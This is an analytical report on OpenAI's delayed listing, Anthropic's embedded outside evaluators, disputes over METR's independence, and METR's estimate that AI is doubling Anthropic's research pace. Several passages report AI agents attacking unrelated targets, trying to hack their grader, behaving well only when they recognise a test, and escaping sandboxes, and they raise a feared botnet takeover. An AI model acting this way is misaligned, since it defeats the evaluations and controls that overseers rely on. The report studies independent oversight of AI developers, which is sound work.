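Lichtenberg (2026) summarized that week's poor financial news in *OpenAI’s ‘leader in waiting’ Greg Brockman on going public*. OpenAI was on course to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it had planned in February. At that rate, the whole $20 billion round would last a little over five months. OpenAI's November revenue was equivalent to about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast.

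On 3 December Brockman told staff to treat "time-discounted revenue", instead of weekly users, as OpenAI's most important measure. Under this measure, a dollar of sales next month counts for more than a dollar in two years. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he asked them to plan projects over six months instead of two years, though OpenAI would continue some long-term work, such as drug development. On 8 December Brockman told *Fortune* that 2027 was still the most likely year for a listing.

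### Safety, the market or a company that was not ready

Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, pointed out that the listing date had been 2027 for months, while the reason given for it changed from valuation to readiness to safety. Stan conceded that the safety reason might still be true, but thought it wrong to report the delay as a decision made that week.

OpenAI's actions were partly consistent with the market being the main obstacle. It pulled back when share prices fell, as the *Times* story appeared while SpaceX's shares were about a third below their peak. To get the price it wanted, it turned in September to private investors who seemed willing to value it at more than $1 trillion. But the market cannot explain why Friar already preferred 2027 in October 2025, eight months before SpaceX listed. The market was also still open to AI companies in autumn 2026,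 since Anthropic completed an even larger IPO than SpaceX's that November, according to Lichtenberg.

Friar's preference for 2027 survived more than a year of changing conditions, as it probably would if OpenAI was not ready, because an unready company would keep to a later date whether share prices rose or fell. Rolfes rejects the explanation that OpenAI was not ready. By June it had a draft prospectus, had hired its banks and had won the lawsuit brought by Musk, so he thinks only the price remained unsettled. But having the paperwork ready does not answer Friar's worries about spending commitments and public reporting. The December figures suggest that those worries were reasonable. A listed company that missed its revenue forecast by 20% and overspent its cash plan by 80% could expect its share price to fall and its shareholders to sue.

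The best evidence for the safety explanation is Altman's message to staff in June, which named self-improving AI as a reason to delay the listing. He sent it a month before the Hugging Face break-in and three months before Coxon resigned, so he did not invent the argument in September to answer Coxon. Yet he was also reportedly pressing for a listing that autumn, provided OpenAI could get a $1 trillion valuation. If safety were the main reason, OpenAI would probably have said what had to improve before it listed, but Brockman's November and December statements about the IPO were mostly about revenue and business customers.

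The valuation and Friar's doubts about readiness therefore explain the choice of 2027 better than safety does. Safety may explain why Altman gave up the chance of listing earlier. Friar had told staff in August that OpenAI might go public sooner if its growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). On 8 September she told investors that revenue from business customers had risen 32% between June and July. Altman ruled out 2026 three days later. This probably cost OpenAI little, because its advisers had already warned that a 2026 listing would mean a lower price, so his statement is weak evidence that OpenAI would accept a large loss for safety. Coxon's resignation may have affected how Altman explained the delay, but OpenAI had leaned towards 2027 long before it.

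### Whether a listing makes it harder to slow down

If OpenAI were listed and stopped training its best model for three months, its share price might fall within hours. Employees' shares would be worth less, OpenAI would raise less money by selling new ones, and rivals could recruit more easily. Executives who expected this might choose a shorter pause or none. This pressure would not depend on shareholders' votes, so the Foundation's power to appoint the board would not remove it.

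Brockman's memo is direct evidence that preparing for a listing changes what managers pay attention to. He told staff that becoming a public company would bring more scrutiny of OpenAI's business figures, and asked them to accept the pressures that go with a disciplined business "but resist those which get in the way of the mission" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*). The memo shows that the expectations of future shareholders were part of OpenAI's planning even though the company stayed private in 2026, but it does not show that OpenAI cut any safety work.

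A private company that loses money also has reasons not to slow down. OpenAI must keep persuading investors to fund it, and in October some of them reduced their commitments within weeks of the first talks. A large IPO could give it several years of cash and, for a time, more freedom to accept lower revenue. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August shows that a private company can stop briefly, but it is weak evidence about a longer, expensive pause or about what OpenAI would have done as a listed company.

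Staying private therefore helps safety most when a company has plenty of cash and patient investors. OpenAI was closer to meeting these conditions in March than in December.

### Lawsuits under section 367

A listing would also lower the stake that shareholders need to sue OpenAI's directors under Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations. Section 367 of the state's corporation law, in the subchapter *Public Benefit Corporations*, lets shareholders of a listed company bring such a suit if they own $2 million of shares, instead of 2%. These suits enforce a duty that covers shareholders' finances, the company's stated purpose and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects.

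At a valuation of $1 trillion, 2% of OpenAI is worth $20 billion, as much as the company hoped to raise in its entire autumn round. While OpenAI is private, only the Foundation, Microsoft and a few other large investors could hope to reach that threshold. If it listed at the same valuation, the threshold would fall on the first day of trading to $2 million of shares, which 200 people holding $10,000 each could reach together.

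Because the directors must balance several interests, investors can sue them for giving too little weight to any one. If OpenAI held back a profitable model, investors could argue that its directors had neglected shareholders' financial interests. If it released a model after hurried tests, other investors, such as an advocacy group, could buy $2 million of shares and argue that the directors had neglected OpenAI's purpose of benefiting humanity.

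Either group would struggle to win. A director who is well informed and has no personal stake in a decision meets the duty, unless the decision is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Unless the company's charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the interests has not acted in bad faith or disloyally. This matters because Delaware lets companies shield directors from damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty.

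OpenAI's directors would have a further defence against investors who wanted faster growth, because their agreement with Delaware's attorney general lets them consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety and security. The dispute would then be over whether a particular decision was about safety, a term that OpenAI had not publicly defined.

Even a weak lawsuit takes up directors' time, and one that survived the early stages could force OpenAI to hand over internal documents. Safety advocates might value those documents more than a ruling. Investors who want growth have other ways to sue after a sharp fall in the share price that do not depend on section 367, such as claiming that the company misled them. The lower threshold helps both groups, but it probably helps the advocates more because they have fewer alternatives.

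### What a listing would reveal

The main argument for listing sooner is disclosure. OpenAI's draft prospectus is confidential, and delaying the IPO also delays the date by which the company must publish one. Rolfes expected a prospectus to set out OpenAI's obligations to buy computing power in far more detail than private investors had demanded. Those obligations also matter for safety, because a company that must pay for data centres whether or not it uses them has less room to pause.

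A prospectus might also reduce the uncertainty about the Safety and Security Committee. Companies generally have to file their most important contracts alongside the prospectus, and these could include the unpublished agreement that gives the committee approval rights over the for-profit. After the IPO, regular reports would show how much cash OpenAI had left and how badly it needed new revenue.

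Delaware law also requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years on progress towards its stated purpose. The report must give the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure them, and facts about how well the company has met them. A private company can keep this report among its shareholders unless its charter or bylaws require publication, but a listed company would find this hard because anyone can buy a share.

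Securities law requires companies to disclose what investors need to know. A failed safety test or an AI agent's escape from a sandbox might never appear in a financial filing if it had little effect on the business. Outsiders would need access to the models and the company's internal records to learn about such failures.

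## Anthropic's pledge to admit outside evaluators, and its critics

On 12 September 2026, the day *Fortune* published its interview with Altman, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to letting evaluators from other organisations work inside the company with access close to an employee's. He also called on the whole AI industry to slow down. Critics doubted that evaluators whom Anthropic chooses and can dismiss would restrain it. They objected in particular to METR, which Amodei had named as an example.

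### Why Amodei wanted to slow down

Amodei thought a 2023 open letter's call for a pause in AI development made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent, so researchers would have learned little about alignment from the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought models were capable enough to be worth studying, and that an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

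Two developments convinced Amodei that researchers needed that time. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. He wrote that such self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

The other development was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei stressed that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. They did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence that agents can be misaligned in this way, but not for the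 6-to-12-month estimate, which depends on how fast capabilities grow.

Amodei proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to its models and training.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some agreements of this kind would be legally difficult without government support.
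- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, gave a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons as a possible starting point.

Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies, and asked governments to require its competitors to do the same. Admitting evaluators does not slow development, but Amodei argued that promises to slow down are worth little unless outsiders can verify them. Until companies agree on limits, however, the evaluators can only check whether Anthropic follows its own policies, and Anthropic removed its pledge to halt development from those policies in February.

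### What Anthropic promised

Evaluators would check whether Anthropic was following its safety practices and keeping its commitments. They would report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models, both finished and in training. Nolan reported that they would work inside the company permanently, with the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.

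Access to training matters because a finished model may behave well only when it recognises a test, which Coxon said models now do routinely. An evaluator who can examine the training may be able to see whether it rewarded cheating, even if the cheating doesn't show up in tests of the finished model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said evaluators would also be able to follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys its models, and to speak directly to employees.

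The right to publish addresses a weakness in Anthropic's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quoted Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball, who grades companies on their documentation, took this as a concession that a long report may be incomplete. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that when Anthropic admitted a team from METR in October, it kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

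Anthropic had not settled much of the arrangement when Amodei announced it. On 18 September it named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and acknowledged that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. There was also no established way to fund them.

### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei cited banking as a precedent because government supervisors sometimes work inside banks alongside the staff. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keep teams of examiners at the largest banks. The auditors who check a listed company's accounts are another possible model. The table compares both with Anthropic's evaluators.

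| | Bank supervisors | Auditors of listed companies | Anthropic's evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | A government agency | A committee of the company's board | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | The agency, often from compulsory fees on banks | The company | Anthropic pays for Accenture's work; METR accepts no cash from AI companies |
| Can the firm expel them? | No | Yes, but it must disclose this and any recent disagreements | Yes |
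| What can they order? | Their agency can stop a practice, impose fines and remove executives | Nothing, but they can refuse to approve the accounts | Nothing, but they can publish findings |

Banks also help pay for their own supervision, so payment by the company does not by itself make oversight worthless. But Anthropic can stop paying an evaluator, whereas a bank cannot withhold its fees from an agency because it dislikes the examiners.

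The difference in legal power matters more. If examiners find that a bank is taking dangerous risks, their agency can order it to stop. If METR found that a training run was dangerous, it could warn Anthropic and perhaps the public, but Anthropic could continue. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, made this objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), published in the online journal Tech Policy Press. He wrote that supervisors are in banks only because the government requires them, and that monitoring fails without the threat of severe fines.

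Legal power does not guarantee good supervision. The Federal Reserve's examiners found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but did not make it fix them quickly enough. Anthropic's plan is also more open in one respect, because American bank examiners' findings are generally confidential. Embedded evaluators have to rely on how customers, investors and politicians react to what they publish.

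### The rules for auditors

Auditors resemble Anthropic's evaluators more closely, since the company they examine chooses and pays them. But American law restricts the relationship. A listed company must have an audit. The audit firm and the staff working on the audit may not own the client's shares, and the firm may not keep the client's books. The partner in charge must hand over the audit after five years. If the company hires a member of the audit team into a top finance job within a year, it generally has to change audit firms. A company that dismisses its auditor must announce this within four business days.

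Congress introduced several of these rules in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had also paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, large consulting fees. Karpf thought Amodei's plan was closer to that relationship than to modern bank supervision. His example supports his worry about money, but it weakens his claim that monitoring works because the government compels it, since the law already required Enron to have an audit and Andersen still failed.

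Anthropic could adopt some of these protections without waiting for Congress. For example, it could promise to announce immediately when it ends an evaluator's access and to let the evaluator publish a reply. That would make it harder for Anthropic to expel an evaluator for reporting bad news.

### METR's ties to Anthropic

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, made the most detailed criticism of the plan. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argued that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had.

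Gyges began with METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also houses some of those companies' staff. Gyges praised METR's candour but thought it had understated the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as having a conflict of interest, and so might one whose managers had such a history with the client's managers. By that standard, Gyges wrote, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly.

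METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research. Gyges valued this free use at millions of dollars. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, so some free use is part of the access. Free use for METR's other research is closer to a donation, and an AI company could withdraw it.

Gyges also traced money from Coefficient Giving, the main funder of nonprofit work on AI, whose principal donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Gyges conceded that METR seemed to have mostly cut that tie, but noted that its latest funding included $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges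 suspected an understanding that this money would reach METR, but admitted having no proof.

The objection does not need that proof. The American test is whether a reasonable investor who knew the facts would doubt an auditor's objectivity, and the family and financial ties could raise such doubts even if nobody had arranged anything. The ties do not show that METR has softened a finding. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR had questioned the methods in an Anthropic risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. Either an independent evaluator or a slightly friendly one could have reached that conclusion.

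Karpf expected the ties to grow once evaluators started working inside Anthropic. He had seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He thought evaluators would eventually apply to join the company if they had the same skills as its staff and worked with the same data at neighbouring desks for perhaps a fifth of the pay. If Anthropic's investors matched the salaries instead, the evaluators would depend on those investors.

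In November, METR published a review of what Anthropic had written about the risks of automating AI research. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) pointed out that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR's disclosure checklist nevertheless recorded no conflict under employment, because it covered only staff who worked for Anthropic at the time of the evaluation.

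The checklist comes from AEF-1, a 19-page set of guidelines by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. Bak-Coleman compared its employment question with the policy of the scientific journal *PNAS*, which treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. He also found that a former OpenAI employee, Tom Cunningham, had worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, and that the report's checklist did not mention his recent job. A ban on hiring from AI companies would make it harder for METR to find people who understand how those companies work. The job talks are harder to defend, because American auditing standards require an auditor who is discussing a job with a client to leave the audit.

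### METR's size and authority

METR has told reporters that it has about 35 employees, and Gyges thought only a small fraction of them evaluate models. Anthropic employs thousands of people. Gyges concluded that METR could not even record what the company was doing, let alone check it.

METR's work suggests that its size limits how much it can review more than what it can find. METR says that two people, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities during three weeks of testing how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents. But METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report only on 20 October and 5 November. If Amodei is right that AI could become far more dangerous within 6 to 12 months, a delay of two or three months is a serious weakness. Evaluators inside the company might work faster because they would not have to wait for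 a finished report.

Gyges called the lack of authority the least important objection, though it may be the hardest to fix. METR's staff know that Anthropic can exclude them if they are difficult. Bak-Coleman warned that hoping for future access can influence an evaluation, and that the AEF-1 guidelines cannot prevent this. Gyges thought Anthropic could at least have signed a legal agreement giving a professional auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

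Gyges called Amodei's comparison with bank regulators a "malicious lie" and METR complicit for not correcting it. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had denied ever meaning to present itself as an auditor or as a source of "meaningful oversight or accountability". It described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and said its main goal was to develop the science of evaluation. The statement weakens the charge of complicity, but it supports Gyges's view that METR was not a bank-style supervisor.

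### Accenture

Accenture is large enough to supply far more evaluators than METR can. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, was to lead the work, which includes red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. They announced the partnership ten days after Coxon resigned. That is little time to negotiate such a large commitment, so they had probably begun planning it before his resignation.

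In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, published on the news site The Next Web, Stanciuc (2026) objected that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly, even though Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic explained that neither existed yet. Accenture was also already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

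A month later Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out its own test of independence, under which evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would add only about 0.3% to that each year, so Accenture would not depend on the fee. Its wider business is a greater concern, because Accenture helps companies adopt AI and a report that Claude was unsafe could put off its customers. American rules bar audit firms from most business relationships with their clients for this reason.

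### The case for the pledge

Anthropic had already let METR review some of its safety work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two Claude models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, along with other material. METR could criticise the argument, but Anthropic had written the report and chosen its subject. On paper, embedded evaluators are a considerable advance on these earlier reviews, because they could look for problems that the company had left out or had not noticed, even while a model was still in training.

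The pledge also gave competitors something to match. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would "do the same" (Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Anthropic relies on this kind of imitation, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) gives an example from recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. Altman's quick reply fits this account, but he also said that OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks, and the same public pressure may have moved both companies.

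Anthropic may not keep its pledge to admit outside evaluators if doing so becomes expensive. In October the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed actions by Anthropic that he thought conflicted with its stated caution, including dropping its pledge to halt development. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduced, Amodei pointed to costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, such as strict safeguards against biological weapons and support for a California AI safety law. He defended dropping the pledge to halt development by saying Anthropic needed flexibility. His examples show that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but it could also use that flexibility to limit what evaluators see.

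In November Amodei proposed laws that would require embedded evaluators, risk assessment, testing and auditing, and limit the speed of AI development. A legal requirement could answer the objection that Anthropic is free to withdraw the access it grants evaluators. Karpf had already objected that Amodei wants the government to impose practices Anthropic has adopted, which would give Anthropic an advantage over rivals. The requirement could still be a good one, but that advantage is a reason for Congress rather than Anthropic to decide who qualifies as independent and what evaluators may publish.

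## What METR was allowed to see and publish at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as an employee. Three weeks later METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Anthropic had removed from the report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders could check only part of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

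### The terms of 15 October

Anthropic gave the six evaluators company hardware and a place to work. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that they could use Anthropic's tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team. Boero (2026) stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic gave up any veto over what they published. However, the company kept a limited right to require redactions.

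Anthropic's evaluators also included Accenture and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats. The company was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face, the target of July's break-in.

Anthropic said it would not publish some information about safety, either because the information would help people who want to misuse AI or because, like details of training and computing power, it is commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to study this material so that they could give the public evidence and "reasoned conclusions" about the risks. Its stated aim was to bring evaluators' understanding of its systems closer to its own. How much the public learns depends on what the evaluators are allowed to publish.

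METR's rights to publish improved that autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, though METR made small changes in response to its comments. The reviewers saw only the internal version of one risk report, and they expected different terms in future.

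METR said Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from the reports METR published on 5 November. In return, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR had set out this approach on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. The right to disclose redactions is valuable because readers might otherwise assume that a report with little detail came from a limited investigation. But almost everything an evaluator learns inside an AI company is non-public, so Anthropic could cut a report to little more than METR's conclusions.

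By mid-October Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". This pledge covered other companies too, but it was looser than Anthropic's own. A company could meet it by hiring a firm to test each finished model, without letting anyone watch the training or publish freely. Amodei later wrote that the Accord "advocated" steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, which is weaker than requiring them.

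### METR started before Coxon resigned

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also describes about 11 weeks of work from mid-August to late October. METR began nearly four weeks before Coxon resigned and a month before Amodei's pledge, so neither event can have prompted the investigation.

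Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

In his second essay, at the end of November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators since his first essay. That may be accurate for the employee-like access announced in October, but METR's investigation was already nine weeks old by then. The public pressure in September may have improved METR's terms or led Anthropic to publicise them, but it did not bring METR into the company.

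### How METR measured the speed-up

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI doing research and development.

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D, relying partly on a survey about how people used them. METR (2026) objected in May that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since, and it criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

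METR examined that possibility with much better evidence in its autumn assessment. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time workers, held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which METR called this access "unprecedented" and listed further material, including benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one.

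The published estimate relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR plotted the scores against time and compared the slope from March 2024 to October 2025 with the slope since then. The later slope was 1.9 times as steep (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so in the last year Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress at the old rate.

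dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph and used a trend of 29 points a year. If that is the recent trend, the earlier rate was about 15 points a year.

Scores for unreleased models strengthened METR's case. Mowshowitz noted that someone who saw only the released models could argue that Anthropic had made a single leap with its Mythos models and otherwise kept to its old pace. The unreleased models' scores make that argument hard to sustain. dprkay accepted METR's case against a leap alone, but found that a leap followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted the data well. The difference matters for forecasts because a leap that came from introducing a new family of models might not happen again soon, whereas a steeper slope suggests a lasting change in how quickly Anthropic improves its models.

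METR's overall judgment was less certain than the statistical estimate. It thought Anthropic was likely improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributed this view to most, but not necessarily all, of the staff who worked on the assessment. Other ways of analysing the index gave figures from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

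When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR said Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case the company's real acceleration could be smaller than 1.9. It said other developers may instead have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make those models a poor comparison.

The index also covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a clear way to judge success. METR was unsure how far progress on such tasks carries over to broader real-world abilities. Anthropic's models had also come close to the maximum score on more and more of its benchmarks, which leaves less room to measure improvement. Two weeks later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported tests of public models and concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research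 were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

The result does not seem to reflect METR's expectations, since its team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's rate of progress doubled and the causes add together, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

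METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. Other explanations besides AI remain, such as better researchers or an unusually good run of ideas. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the start of the acceleration in late 2025. It also warned that earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

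Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) used this figure to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and his conclusion. Even if Kwa was right, models would not necessarily improve twice as fast, because researchers also need computing power to run experiments.

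People still directed the most important work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The finding supports Amodei's claim that recursive self-improvement had begun, but only in the sense that AI was helping people build better AI.

Some readers drew more dramatic conclusions. Ajeya Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Mowshowitz thought a similar extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also interpreted METR's findings as showing no bottleneck or sharp fall in returns that would prevent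 further acceleration.

A measured doubling in the rate of progress is not enough to support these forecasts. The rate could double once and then level off if experiments, computing power or human judgment became the limit, as Lambert expects. METR's evidence about such limits is therefore essential to the forecasts, but Anthropic redacted the details.

### What Anthropic told the public in August

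Whether the speed-up exceeds a factor of two matters under Anthropic's own safety policy. Cotra summarised the version in force since July, which defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic reaches it on two conditions:

- It observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

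In its public risk report that August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. METR also read the private version, which was less definite, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

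METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by calling this roughly two rather than less than two.

The public wording was not false, since it matched Anthropic's best estimate. But it concealed how close that estimate was to the threshold and that Anthropic thought it might already have exceeded two. Readers needed both facts to judge whether Anthropic was about to cross its own warning threshold. They learned these facts because METR could compare the two versions, a clear benefit of giving evaluators private material.

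METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met that threshold.

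METR's figures leave some doubt about whether Anthropic has reached the policy's threshold of two. The estimate of 1.9 is slightly below it, and the confidence interval extends well to either side. The policy also uses the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference, which may be higher than the average rate METR used. But the policy counts acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as what it has already observed, and AI need only be a plausible cause. A company progressing at 1.9 times the old rate and still accelerating would therefore struggle to argue that it was below the threshold.

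### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by saying that METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful in reaching them. Anthropic's stated purpose was to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

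METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny's summary of that table, together with METR's other findings, gives a fair idea of what outsiders can check.

| Question | What METR published | What readers cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are Anthropic's models improving? | A graph of index scores, the estimate of 1.9 and the results of other methods | Key intermediate measures of progress |
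| What is causing the acceleration? | The rough figure of 80% for AI and the finding that compute growth was not the cause | Estimates of algorithmic progress, and figures for each stage of training |
| Will it continue? | General reasons why the true acceleration could be higher or lower | Details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models |
| How does Anthropic divide its computing power between capabilities and safety? | No finding | The division itself, because Anthropic dropped the planned check |

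The estimate of past progress is the easiest for readers to check. For example, dprkay removed METR's trend lines, plotted different groups of models and fitted new lines to them. This tests METR's interpretation of the scores, but outsiders cannot check the scores of unreleased models because they cannot run them. The reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are harder to examine, and most of the evidence on whether the acceleration will continue is secret.

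Mowshowitz inferred that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. This may be right, but METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it, so not all of it clearly supported METR's conclusions.

Anthropic justifies the redactions partly on safety grounds. If it published methods that doubled its rate of progress, competitors could copy them and the whole industry would accelerate, which Amodei wants to avoid. Keeping the methods secret also protects Anthropic's commercial lead. Outsiders cannot tell which interest mattered more in any particular redaction, and Anthropic could remove material without METR's agreement.

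Cotra had proposed a stricter standard in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that outsiders might have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions. It therefore called for evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Companies could then learn from one another's safety work, and scientists who do not profit from faster development could help set standards. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to choose a friendly one. Cotra accepted that evaluators would need to leave out some trade secrets.

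METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal, which makes its conflicts of interest more important. It disclosed that the team member whose job talks Bak-Coleman criticised had received an offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without the conflict had reviewed the person's work. These were sensible precautions, but readers would not have to depend on them if they could see the evidence. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

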